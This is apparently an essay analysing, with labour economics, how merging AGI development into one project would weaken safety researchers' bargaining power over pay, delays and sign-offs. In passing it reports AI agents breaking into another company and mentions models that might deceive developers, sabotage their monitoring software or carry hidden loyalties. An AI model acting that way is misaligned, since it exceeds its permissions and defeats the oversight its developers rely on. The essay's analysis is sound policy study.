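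Only the quarter of hospital mergers that raised local concentration the most had a detectable effect on pay. Four years after one of these mergers, skilled office staff earned 4 percent less than they would have without it, and nurses and pharmacy workers earned 6.8 percent less, according to a summary of the study in NIHCM's *Labor Market Power*. Cafeteria and laundry workers had no measurable losses. Mergers between hospitals in different areas, which left local competition unchanged, had no effect on pay, so the losses probably did not come from the disruption of merging. Strong unions reduced the losses among nurses.

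This pattern fits the distinction between transferable and specialized skills. A project's security engineers are roughly comparable to the cafeteria workers, and its interpretability researchers to the nurses. Robinson's theory predicts that merged hospitals would employ fewer people, but Prager and Schmitt found no sign of this in the 2019 version of the study. They think the difficulty of finding another job better explains the lower pay. A single project might likewise pay its safety researchers less, or listen to them less, without employing fewer of them.

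Extrapolating from these mergers to a single AGI project would be risky. A merger of the four leading companies in the 2025 headcount would raise the concentration index by about 6,600 points, from 3,400 to 10,000. Prager and Schmitt cite two estimates of how pay varies with concentration. Azar and colleagues link an increase of about 6,000 points with 17 percent lower pay, while Benmelech and colleagues link an increase of about 3,500 points with pay only 1 to 2 percent lower. The estimates are based on different definitions of labour markets, and both are correlations. If an employer closes because demand for its product has fallen, concentration rises and pay may fall without either causing the other.

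Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2016), in *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets*, studied a reform in the United Arab Emirates that increased competition for workers by relaxing limits on migrants' moves between employers. Migrants who were already there earned more afterwards. More of them changed employers, but firms also kept more of their workers because fewer migrants left the country. A safety researcher who is unhappy at the only AGI project would face a similar choice to migrants before the reform, between staying and leaving frontier work entirely. The reform suggests that an employer can gain from letting people move to other employers if they would otherwise leave altogether.

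The reform did less for migrants who had not yet arrived. Firms recruited fewer of them and paid them less, presumably because a recruit who could later move to a competitor was worth less to the firm. Rights that give existing safety staff more bargaining power could similarly make a project less willing to hire and train new staff.

Evidence from Austria points the other way. Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020), in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, studied four reforms of unemployment benefits between 1976 and 2001. Each raised benefits only for workers whose previous pay fell within certain ranges, by as much as 28 percent in the 1985 reform. Austrians who quit can claim benefits after 28 days, so higher benefits made it easier to threaten to leave.

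In the 2018 version of their paper, Jäger and colleagues calculated that if pay followed Nash's bargaining rule with unemployment as the outside option, an extra dollar of unemployment benefits should raise pay by 39 cents. It actually raised pay by less than one cent, and they could rule out an increase of more than three cents. Pay did not respond even among people who were likely to face long unemployment or had just been unemployed.

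Their prediction was high because they assumed that workers have little bargaining strength. Studies of how firms share extra profits with staff suggest that workers get only about a tenth of the surplus, and a worker with such a small share depends almost entirely on her outside option. If the researcher's share in Nash's rule were a tenth instead of a half, she would fall from 62 points to 17 in the example when her rival offer disappeared. The Austrian results are hard to reconcile with such a steep fall, at least if workers' outside option is unemployment.

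The four studies may have found different results because the no-poach agreements and the largest hospital mergers took away jobs that people would have accepted, and the Emirati reform gave workers access to such jobs, whereas the Austrian reforms only made unemployment somewhat less unpleasant. Few people with a good job would choose unemployment either way. This fits the idea that outside options set a minimum for what an employer must offer.

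Rival job offers do not fully explain why unemployment benefits have so little effect on wages. People who have just come out of unemployment usually have no rival offer, so benefits should affect their wages, but Jäger and colleagues found at most small effects. They consider a model in which the main threat is to prolong the negotiation more promising. If that model is right, how each side fares during a dispute matters more than its alternatives if talks fail.

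The studies suggest that losing other frontier laboratories as possible employers would weaken a safety researcher's bargaining position much more than losing, say, some of her savings. Being able to live comfortably without a job would add little to her influence unless she was prepared to stop working.

### From pay to influence

These effects probably run in the same direction for influence as for pay. The no-poach agreements also lowered stock bonuses and job satisfaction, particularly ratings of pay and of opportunities for advancement. Prager and Schmitt cite an earlier study of hospital mergers, by Currie and colleagues, which found that the mergers had no effect on nurses' wages but made nurses work harder. An employer with more market power can evidently worsen working conditions without cutting pay.

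The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over, because the workers in these studies kept some of their other employers, while a single AGI project's researchers might have no other employer for their specialized skills. In the pay rule, a fall in elasticity from 4 to about 3 would be enough to produce losses like those of the Silicon Valley workers or the nurses. A fall from 4 to 1 would cut pay by more than a third.

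Pay can change by small amounts, but a training run either stops or continues. If stopping it would reduce the project's value by 50 points, a researcher whose share of that value is 70 points could get it stopped and have 20 points left for her salary. With a share of 45, she could not get it stopped even if she worked for nothing, though a colleague with the same share could still get a test that reduced the project's value by 40 points. A moderate loss of bargaining power could therefore leave most small requests unaffected but rule out the large ones, which are presumably the ones that matter in an emergency.

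Promises about influence are harder to enforce than promises about pay. If a project agrees to pay $300,000 and pays $250,000, the researcher can go to court with her contract and her bank statements. If it agrees to take safety seriously and then ignores her report, she would struggle to prove a breach. A researcher with good jobs open to her elsewhere can respond to a broken promise by leaving, but one without them would do better to ask for things she can check, such as a fixed number of computing hours or a date after which she may publish.

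Bargaining power may matter less for a researcher's influence over safety decisions than for her pay. Every extra dollar of her salary costs the project a dollar, but she and her managers both want to avoid a catastrophe. Managers who expect to suffer from a dangerous system may stop a training run because her evidence convinced them, and good evidence is just as convincing from someone with no other job offers. She still needs bargaining power when managers doubt her evidence, or accept it and want to go ahead anyway. This could happen often, since evidence about future AI systems is rarely conclusive.

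### The researcher who thinks she is needed

Many safety researchers took their jobs because they believed their work would make AI less dangerous. If one of them resigned, she would lose her salary and leave behind a project that she thinks is more dangerous without her.

A researcher's concern about the harm her departure would do to safety lowers the value of her outside option. In the original example, a position at a rival laboratory was worth 60 points to her and gave her a share of 70. If she puts the harm from leaving at 30 points, leaving is worth only 30, and her share by Nash's rule drops by 15 points to 55, before any employer has disappeared. If outside options only set a minimum, her share drops from 60 to 50, and greater concern would not lower it further.

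When there are several frontier developers, a safety researcher can leave one and reduce the danger at another, perhaps more effectively if the new one listens to her. If they merge into one, leaving means giving up any direct influence on the systems she fears. The merger therefore takes away her rival offer and also raises the harm she expects from resigning. With an outside option of 10 points and an expected harm of 30, Nash's rule would give her 30 points.

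In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues argue that a bargainer can dismiss a threat as "mere bombast" unless the person making it would be better off carrying it out. Managers might reasonably dismiss a threat to quit from a researcher who has told them for years that the project would be more dangerous without her. In *Bargaining Power, Fear of Disagreement, and Wage Settlements*, Svejnar (1986) treats the fear or cost of disagreement as separate from bargaining power in a model of wage bargaining that he tested on US industry. Two researchers with equal skills and the same job offers could get different terms because one is more afraid of what would follow if the talks failed.

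Over time the project might come to employ mostly researchers who are convinced that their presence helps, because those who conclude that they are making no difference have the least reason to stay. The researchers who remain would tend to find it hardest to threaten to leave. This effect is speculative, but it would compound the problem Hirschman described, in which the people who complain most are often the first to go.

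Her position might be stronger than this suggests. She may expect a successor to do the job equally well, in which case her departure would do little harm. She may also decide that her presence mainly lets the project look responsible, and then leaving could seem the safer choice. Her managers also have to guess how she feels. If she has said publicly that she would resign over a particular kind of test result, they might believe her because staying after such a result would damage her reputation.

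The project can also have too much to lose. In the economist Rasmusen's bargaining model, whoever has the bigger share loses more if talks break down, and so has less reason to be tough. When the researcher's share falls from 70 points to 45, the project's rises from 30 to 55. Its fallback is still 20, so it would now lose 35 points in a breakdown instead of 10. Managers who understood this might avoid provoking her. That restraint would disappear if her colleagues or an AI system could do her work, because the project's fallback would rise along with its share.

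### Cheaper delay

A project without rivals would lose much less by waiting than a company in a race, so it might agree to delays that the company would refuse. This is the main reason to think a safety researcher could achieve more at a project without rivals, despite her weaker bargaining position.

If she takes everything she wins as delay, and each week of delay loses the project 10 points while it has rivals, her share of 70 points is enough for seven weeks. After consolidation her share is only 45 points, but if each week now loses the project 5 points, that is enough for nine weeks. She gets more delay than before if the weekly loss falls below about 6.4 points, a drop of about 36 percent, which is the proportion by which consolidation reduces her share.

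When delay harms the project less, it can also be more patient in negotiations. Binmore and colleagues explain that the side that loses less by waiting gets more. In their basic model, when offers follow each other quickly, each side's share is proportional to the rate at which the other side loses value by waiting. If the run stops during the negotiation and both sides lose 2 percent of the value each week, they split 100 points evenly. If the project's losses fall to 1 percent a week while the researcher's stay at 2 percent, the researcher's share falls to a third.

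She may still get a longer delay. If she gives up 10 points for each week of delay, her original 50 points get her five weeks. At 5 points a week, her remaining 33 get her nearly seven. In this model her share always falls by a smaller proportion than the points she must give up per week, so she gains time on balance. But this result depends heavily on the model. In a variant where each side loses a fixed amount in every round of talks, the side that loses less per round gets almost everything, however small the difference. A project that had just lost its rivals could become that side.

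The other things the researcher might want would not all become easier for the project to grant. Giving her computing power would still mean giving up other uses of the chips. Publishing safety research might harm the project less because no competitor could copy the results, but it would also bring less benefit, since a company with rivals can use such research to attract staff and customers. Letting its own employees use its models has few drawbacks with or without competition, apart from the risk of leaks.

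The argument also depends on managers hurrying because of competition. They might instead want to finish quickly because investors are waiting, a president wants results before an election, or they expect AGI to cure diseases. Losing their rivals would do little to change those reasons.

The largest exception is a foreign race. A Chinese laboratory, for example, could put pressure on an American project's managers but would never employ its staff. If each week of delay still counted for 10 points, the researcher's 45 points would secure four and a half weeks instead of seven, because she would have lost her alternatives.

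Hadshar and Davidson considered two possible outcomes of merging the American companies. If the merger lengthened their lead over China, delay would become less risky, which might offset the bargaining power a safety researcher lost by having no other employers to go to. If it made China speed up instead, delay could become riskier than before the merger, and her managers could then refuse her requests for it on grounds of national security.

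## What the project loses when safety researchers refuse to work

The earlier bargaining examples mostly assumed that the project would keep only 20 of the 100 points if a safety researcher stopped working. That number is probably too low if only one researcher stops. A project with plenty of capable safety researchers would lose very little, because it could replace her or divide her work among the others. It would lose much more if all of them stopped at once.

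### Bargaining alone and together

Suppose, with invented figures, that ten researchers with similar skills do all the project's safety work. If one leaves, the other nine can cover most of her work, so the project loses only 2 points. If all ten leave, it loses 80. Each could get 1 point elsewhere. When one researcher negotiates alone, she and the project have 1 point to split, which is the 2 the project would lose without her minus the 1 she could get elsewhere. Nash's rule splits that point equally, so she gets 1.5 points in total. If all ten negotiate this way, together they get 15.

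If the researchers instead negotiate as a group and all refuse to work until they have a deal, their combined alternatives are worth 10 points and the project's fallback is worth 20. That leaves 70 points to split. The group gets its 10 points plus half of the 70, which is 45 in total, or 4.5 each. This triples each researcher's share, even though her skills and job offers haven't changed.

Economists call a market with one buyer and one seller a bilateral monopoly. If a single AGI project had to negotiate with a union of all the qualified safety researchers, the situation would be close to a bilateral monopoly. Competition does not set the terms in such a market. In the example, the two sides could agree on any split that gives the group at least 10 points and no more than the 80 the project is willing to give. If talks break down, the damage is also greater than usual, because neither side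 can turn to anyone else.

The researchers would have to stay united. If only one of them understands an important monitoring system, she already has a strong bargaining position and gains less by joining the others, so the project could try to win her over with a generous private deal. It could also recruit replacements from each year's AI safety fellows.

Staff can also misjudge how well their employer would cope without them. In August 1981 about 13,000 US air traffic controllers went on strike against the Federal Aviation Administration, which employed nearly all the country's controllers for civilian flights. Federal employees have no right to strike, and President Reagan gave the controllers 48 hours to return, then dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and staff who had not joined the strike kept a reduced service running while the agency trained replacements.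 The dismissed controllers had scarce skills but almost nowhere else to use them. If the US government ran a single AGI project with its own employees, those employees would be in much the same position.

### How a pay floor can create jobs

In a competitive labour market, some people usually lose their jobs when a union pushes up pay. This need not happen when there is only one employer. The laboratory in the earlier example pays ten researchers $300,000 each and has to raise everyone's pay by $10,000 to attract each extra one. Suppose the tenth researcher's work is worth $400,000 to the laboratory, and each further researcher's is worth $20,000 less than the last. An eleventh would cost $410,000, including the raises for the others, but her work would be worth only $380,000, so the laboratory stops at ten.

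Now suppose a union agreement sets minimum pay at $330,000, which is enough to attract 13 people. The laboratory has to pay that rate however many people it hires, so each additional researcher adds only $330,000 to the payroll. Even the thirteenth researcher's work is worth $340,000, so the laboratory hires all 13.

| Minimum pay | People willing to take the job | People hired |
|---|---|---|
| None (the laboratory pays $300,000) | 10 | 10 |
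| $330,000 | 13 | 13 |
| $370,000 | 17 | 11 |
| $410,000 | 21 | 9 |

A moderate pay floor increases hiring because the employer no longer has to raise everyone's pay to attract one more recruit. A floor set too high causes the usual job losses, and a union would have to guess how high is too high. Even a moderate floor may add few jobs in practice. Prager and Schmitt found that hospital mergers lowered pay without shrinking the workforce, which suggests that employers with market power do not always hold back on hiring.

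A union could also bargain for minimum terms other than pay, such as computing power and a right to publish.

### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

The best-known case of AI staff acting together lasted less than a week. On Friday, 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost the chairmanship of the board and resigned the same day. By Monday morning Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had announced it was hiring both men to lead a new AI research group.

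OpenAI's staff then sent the board a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and reinstated the two men. About 500 people had signed by Monday morning, and soon more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees had. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for all OpenAI employees. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly promised to match their existing pay. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement under which Altman would return as chief executive and three of the four directors who had dismissed him would leave the board.

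Microsoft's offer made the threat easy to believe because employees could expect to go on doing similar work with the same colleagues at the same pay. Without the offer, 700 people would have had to say they were ready to give up their salaries together, and many would probably have waited to see what the others did. If they left, the board would have a company with almost no staff, whose technology Microsoft already had a licence to use. Many employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI had been arranging a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

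If only one project were building AGI, its staff could not threaten to move to another developer, as OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft in 2023. They could still stop work together, but they would have to live without pay until one side gave in, and the project's leaders would know that.

The revolt is also an awkward precedent for anyone who hopes that staff power will make AI safer. The board was there to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its commercial interests, and the staff used their bargaining power to overturn its most important decision, the dismissal of the chief executive. They were not voting against safety, because the directors had explained very little, and Emmett Shear, briefly the interim chief executive, said the dismissal was not over any specific disagreement about safety. But the revolt showed that staff can also use their power to protect a chief executive from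 the people whose job is to restrain him.

Leading safety researchers took the staff's side. Ilya Sutskever, a director, had voted to dismiss Altman but then signed the letter. Jan Leike, who led a team with him on controlling AI systems more capable than people, called on the board to resign. Both men left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike said his team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Supporting the winning side had evidently not got his team the resources it wanted.

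### Letters and unions

Staff at AI companies had been organizing for years before the revolt. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) tried to explain why they sometimes won. His main example was Project Maven, a US military contract at Google. After the contract became public in March 2018, about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it, and by June Google had announced it would not renew it. In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out over sexual harassment, and the walkout helped end compulsory private arbitration for full-time staff.

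Belfield defined bargaining power as the ability to inflict losses on the other side by not agreeing, and to avoid or absorb losses of one's own. He thought AI staff had a lot of it. They were hard to replace because demand for skilled people exceeded supply, and many of the companies sold to consumers, who might care about a scandal. Staff were also willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16 percent of people in AI had quit over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers. He thought the lack of unions and the widespread use of non-disclosure agreements weakened their position.

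Belfield's assessment is now dated, and several of the advantages it describes would shrink or disappear if there were only one project. A project that relied on government money would have few customers to offend. Demand for safety researchers would come from a single employer. Belfield also expected the supply of AI staff to grow, and he warned that they could lose bargaining power if companies moved from research to more routine work that required less skill.

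One of his cases suggests that people outside a single AGI project could still put pressure on it. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced that they would not collaborate with any part of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not develop such weapons. Outsiders could likewise refuse to advise the AGI project, review its work or apply for its jobs, without risking a job there.

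Staff have since begun to organize across companies. Early in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", in support of Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on the US military's use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government still designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI got the contract. Competition weakened the refusal in this respect, because the government could take its business to another company. If only one organization built advanced AI, nobody else could do what its staff refused to do, but the government would have more reason to break their resistance.

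In July 2026 employees of AI companies published another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking the leading developers to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The similar titles do not prove that the letter persuaded him. Also in July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which gave managers their own reasons for caution.

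Employees have made less progress through unions than through letters. The Alphabet Workers Union, which Google employees launched in 2021, has no formal right to bargain for most of the company's staff. In 2025, about 300 Google DeepMind employees in London reportedly sought to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of the company's military work. A venture capitalist's commentary for Brookings suggested other structures, including a staff representative on the board and the elected works councils that advise managers in some countries. A works council could survive consolidation into one organization because it does not depend on employees' willingness to quit.

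### Safety staff and the people who build models

A training run stops if the engineers who keep it going stop work, but it can continue without tests if the people who test the model stop work. A strike by safety staff may therefore do the project little immediate harm and make its systems more dangerous. Many safety researchers would be reluctant to strike for that reason, just as many would be reluctant to resign.

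The more the project relies on safety researchers' work, the more their refusal would harm it. Many of the techniques that keep a model from deceiving its developers also make it more useful, and a company cannot easily sell an agent that attacks other companies. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI put many more people on such problems. Its November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, reports that documented working weeks on safety and alignment grew 77 percent between January and September. Some of this growth came from new hires and some from researchers who moved from other areas. The growth suggests that OpenAI would now find it harder to do without safety work altogether. It also means that OpenAI has more people who could take over from a colleague who refused.

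The company might also worry about upsetting the people who build its models, many of whom care about safety. If these people would quit over managers ignoring the safety team, the team would gain some of their bargaining power. This could be the team's most important source of influence, but it cannot count on their support, because the model builders may be less worried than the safety researchers and have more money tied up in the company's success.

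Safety staff also have indirect influence through recruitment. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi quotes Amodei as saying that when people accept jobs at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei claims that other companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Zvi likes this but worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. A single project would not face this pressure, because nobody could turn it down for a more responsible competitor.

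The Brookings commentary, though otherwise very optimistic about staff power, says that perhaps no single employee can stop the release of a dangerous model. Training can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the company's leaders control the budget. When people resign because they have too little influence, others replace them.

### Required signatures

Safety researchers could stop a training run more directly if it needed their approval. Under a sign-off rule, a run or release cannot go ahead until a particular person approves it in writing.

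A safety researcher can have much more bargaining power if the training run has to wait for her signature. In the earlier example of drawn-out haggling, she got only 30 points because the run continued during the argument. If the run had to wait, she would get 50, even with the same job offers.

Belfield describes a similar position using the political science term "veto player", which means someone whose agreement is necessary for any change to the status quo. Staff who oppose a new military contract have a strong bargaining position because nothing happens if they refuse. Safety researchers who want to stop a training run already under way have a weak one, since the run continues by default. Under a sign-off rule, the default is instead to stop at each point where the project needs a new approval.

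When a project needs a safety researcher's signature, her bargaining power also depends on how quickly managers can find somebody else to sign. Suppose each week of delay loses the project 10 points and appointing a qualified successor takes three weeks. Her refusal then loses the project at most 30 points, plus whatever trouble her dismissal causes. Managers would replace her rather than concede more than that. If they can appoint a successor the same day, refusing to sign gives her little bargaining power.

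On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch because cold weather might stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. NASA officials objected, and after about half an hour of private discussion Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. NASA required the new recommendation in writing, signed by the company. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign, but the signature did not have to be his, so his superior, Joseph Kilminster, signed in Utah and faxed the document to Florida. A seal failed the next morning, and all seven crew members died.

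European medicines law makes such a substitution harder. A manufacturer must have a "qualified person", whose training meets legal standards, certify every batch before sale. The company chooses and pays this person, but it cannot pass the task to whichever manager is willing. A rule for an AGI project could go further by requiring an outside body to approve the dismissal of anyone with a right to sign. It could also keep the run on hold while the post was vacant and require a successor to answer the previous holder's objections in writing.

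Even a well-protected signatory may defer to managers if they chose her because they expected her to. Requiring several signatures reduces this risk, unless managers choose all the signatories. But it also lets more people block a run for bad reasons, such as a dispute over pay.

For now, AI companies mostly leave these decisions to their managers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* said in September 2026 that people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems", but did not specify which people. Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date and that Anthropic alone will decide when the work is good enough.

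Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after a new frontier model finishes training before using it for research on making future models more capable. The rule exempts safety research, so safety staff can use the new model for their own research during those two weeks. But management decides which research counts as safety work.

### When AI can do the work

Automation can weaken safety researchers even if they stick together. If AI systems did so much of their work that the project could keep 50 points without them instead of 20, and their outside option stayed at 10, the two sides would have 40 points to split instead of 70. The researchers' share would fall from 45 points to 30, and they could no longer obtain the test that reduced the project's value by 40 points. If the project could keep 90 points without them, they would have no bargaining power left.

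The two bargaining rules gave different results for how much a researcher loses when her outside option gets worse, but they give the same result here. Suppose AI systems keep working during a dispute, and the two sides split only the remaining value equally. If the work that continues is worth 20 of the 100 points, the researchers get 40. If it is worth 50, they get 25, a loss of 15 points under either rule.

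AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI can do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't mean that AI could replace a quarter of the staff, because people may spend the time they save on tasks that AI cannot do.

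According to OpenAI's November figures, the estimated share of research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate. The agents did best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79 percent of the time, but they succeeded only 29 percent of the time at building environments for training and evaluating models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Many safety researchers spend much of their time building such environments.

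OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. If that estimate is right, a team with agents could lose two in five of its members and still do as well as the full team without agents. It could still do much worse than the full team with agents, which is what the project has before anyone leaves. The question was also hypothetical, and respondents probably did not picture the most experienced two-fifths of their team leaving together.

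The most detailed outside evidence on Anthropic comes from METR, which spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with much uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers were using the models mainly as assistants, not replacements. In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

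On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy concerning AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

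An employee may find it hard to get good evidence of how replaceable she is. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Managers know more than their staff about models still in training, and they could use this in negotiations by hinting that the next model will do her job.

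None of these figures measures how easily AI could replace safety researchers. Both companies hope to automate some safety work. Anthropic published research on automated alignment researchers in August 2026, and OpenAI expects that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research. But when OpenAI asked staff where the main ideas behind its two latest flagship models had come from, those who worked on safety monitoring credited all the ideas to people. Some of those who worked on pretraining had developed ideas for the newer model in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If that difference lasts, the people who build models could lose their bargaining power first, and safety staff would lose their strongest allies while still being hard to replace themselves.

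Anthropic also has a test of research taste, the ability to judge which safety research is worth doing. When the testers remove a shortcut, newer models score lower than older ones, and some do worse than chance. Zvi suggests this may be because the test's answers are opinions that the models don't share. Either way, the results would give a project little reason to let those models choose its safety research.

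A project could still need people after AI becomes good enough to do the research, because it might not trust the AI's results. If it suspects its models of hiding something, it cannot rely on the same models to investigate and needs somebody else to check the answer. If AI did everything except this final check, the few people able to make it would be very hard to replace. A rule requiring a human signature could protect their position. However, the project might eventually decide that it trusted its systems enough to drop the human check, and it would be most tempted to do so when the people responsible for it were delaying the project.

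### Seizing a laboratory without its staff

An argument from June 2026 extends this to nationalization. A government that seized an AI laboratory today would get its chips and model weights, but the staff could resign and leave the government with systems it could not improve. That possibility gives them some protection against a takeover they oppose. Once AI systems do the research, the government would no longer need the staff and could take over the laboratory without their consent.

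AI laboratories are still far from being able to replace their staff with AI. OpenAI's agents succeeded at only a quarter of the tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run its models, and at about a third of those that involved launching training runs. A government that took over a laboratory in late 2026 and lost most of the staff would struggle to train the next model, though it could keep using the existing ones for some time.

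The staff may also have less protection now than the argument implies. They can deter a takeover only if enough of them would leave. Once the government had merged the other American laboratories into its project, leaving would mean giving up frontier AI altogether, and many would presumably stay for the money or to keep some influence. A government might therefore be able to take over well before automation was complete.

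Even a government with fully automated research would have to check whether the systems it had seized did what it wanted. Their previous owners might have built in the secret loyalties that worry Hadshar and Davidson, and the government could not rely on the systems to reveal them. It would need people who understood how the systems had been trained, and most of those people would be among the staff it had just decided were unnecessary.

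## References, clearances and the fear of dismissal

If one organization built all the most capable AI, a researcher it dismissed would lose more than her pay. The organization would hold most of the evidence of what she can do, decide how much of that evidence she could discuss, and be the only place where she could do the same work again. Staff would know this, so the threat of dismissal could silence even those who are never dismissed.

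In the earlier example, under Nash's rule, a researcher's job was worth 70 points to her when a rival laboratory offered her 60, and 45 points when her best alternative was worth only 10. The job is worth less to her once the rival has gone, but she would lose 35 points if dismissed, instead of 10. If she thinks that raising a concern carries a one-in-five chance of dismissal, her expected loss from raising it rises from 2 points to 7.

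### What one employer can withhold

US employers often confirm only a former employee's job title and dates because they fear lawsuits, but in a small field managers can ask people they know. When several laboratories compete, a manager can discount what a rival says about an employee it has just lost. In January 2026 Mira Murati reportedly told the staff of Thinking Machines Lab that it had dismissed one of its co-founders for "unethical conduct". OpenAI hired him anyway. According to Fortune (2026), an OpenAI executive wrote to her staff that two days before the dismissal he had told Murati he was thinking of leaving. The accounts conflict, but a second employer could judge them for itself.

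A single project's opinion of a researcher could also matter at organizations it does not own. A university that studies public models could ignore it, but an evaluator that needs the project's permission to work would have to be more careful. OpenAI can already approve or reject individual members of some outside assessment teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

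Published work protects a researcher because strangers can judge it. If the project kept its safety research secret, someone who had spent five years there might have almost nothing to show another employer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. A project may have good reasons for secrecy, since some safety results would help a thief or a hostile government, but secrecy still damages the researcher's job prospects.

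Confidentiality terms also limit what a researcher can say about a danger. Federal trade-secrets law lets an employee reveal secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. This protection doesn't cover warnings to a journalist or an outside evaluator, or reports of dangers that involve no suspected violation.

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that vest (become the employee's property) over several years. Suppose a researcher is due $1.2 million in shares, with a quarter vesting at the end of each year. If the company dismisses her after one year, she loses $900,000. A competitor could offer her shares to make up the loss, but if only one organization were building AGI, there would be no competitor to do so.

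People who fall out with one laboratory can work at another and come back years later under different managers. But some employers that settle a dispute ask the employee to promise never to apply again. If only one organization builds AGI, that promise could shut a frontier AI safety specialist out of the whole occupation, whereas a bank clerk who made it could still work at other banks. California has banned most of these promises since 2020, though an employer there can still turn down a former employee for other lawful reasons.

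### Working for an audience of one

Economists have a standard model of people who work hard now because of what employers will think of them later. Bengt Holmström set it out in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, which he wrote in 1982 and published in 1999. Employers can't see ability directly. They see results, which depend on ability, effort and luck, and they revise their estimate after each one:

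new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − expected result)

The weight k is the uncertainty about her ability divided by the total uncertainty about ability and luck (both measured as variances). Suppose employers expect a new researcher's work to be worth $300,000 a year, and her first year's work is worth $400,000. If they are as unsure about her ability as about her luck, k is one half, and they now expect $350,000 from her. Each year's work also makes them surer of her ability, so k falls to one third in her second year and one quarter in her third.

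In Holmström's model, employers compete, so a researcher's pay rises to match the new estimate of her ability. A single project could learn that she was better than expected without raising her pay, because nobody else would bid for her. It could still promote the people its managers thought well of and dismiss the others. She would gain far more by impressing her managers than by impressing outsiders, especially in her first years, when each result changes their opinion most.

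Competing employers may take a dismissal as a bad sign too. *Layoffs and Lemons* (1991), by Robert Gibbons and Lawrence Katz, found that US white-collar workers whose employers chose to lay them off later earned less than those who lost their jobs because a whole plant closed. But employers who value different qualities in researchers may interpret a dismissal differently. A laboratory that wants outspoken safety staff, for example, could count a dispute with another company's managers in a candidate's favor.

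What a safety researcher's managers want to hear matters more when they are her only audience. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) explains why employees may tell managers what the managers already believe, even when the managers want the truth. A manager pays a worker to investigate a question but can check her answer only against his own impression. If he rewards her when the two agree, she has a reason to work hard, because careful work and his impression should both tend towards the truth. But if she can guess his impression, she also has a reason to move her answer towards it.

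Suppose a researcher's tests suggest a 10 percent chance that a model would sabotage the software monitoring it, and she has gathered that her manager puts the chance at about 2 percent. If she gives her result and her guess about his opinion equal weight in predicting what he will think, the safest number for her to report is 6 percent. The manager then takes 6 percent as evidence, though it partly reflects his own opinion. If three researchers do the same, he will see three reports that agree and may conclude the matter is settled.

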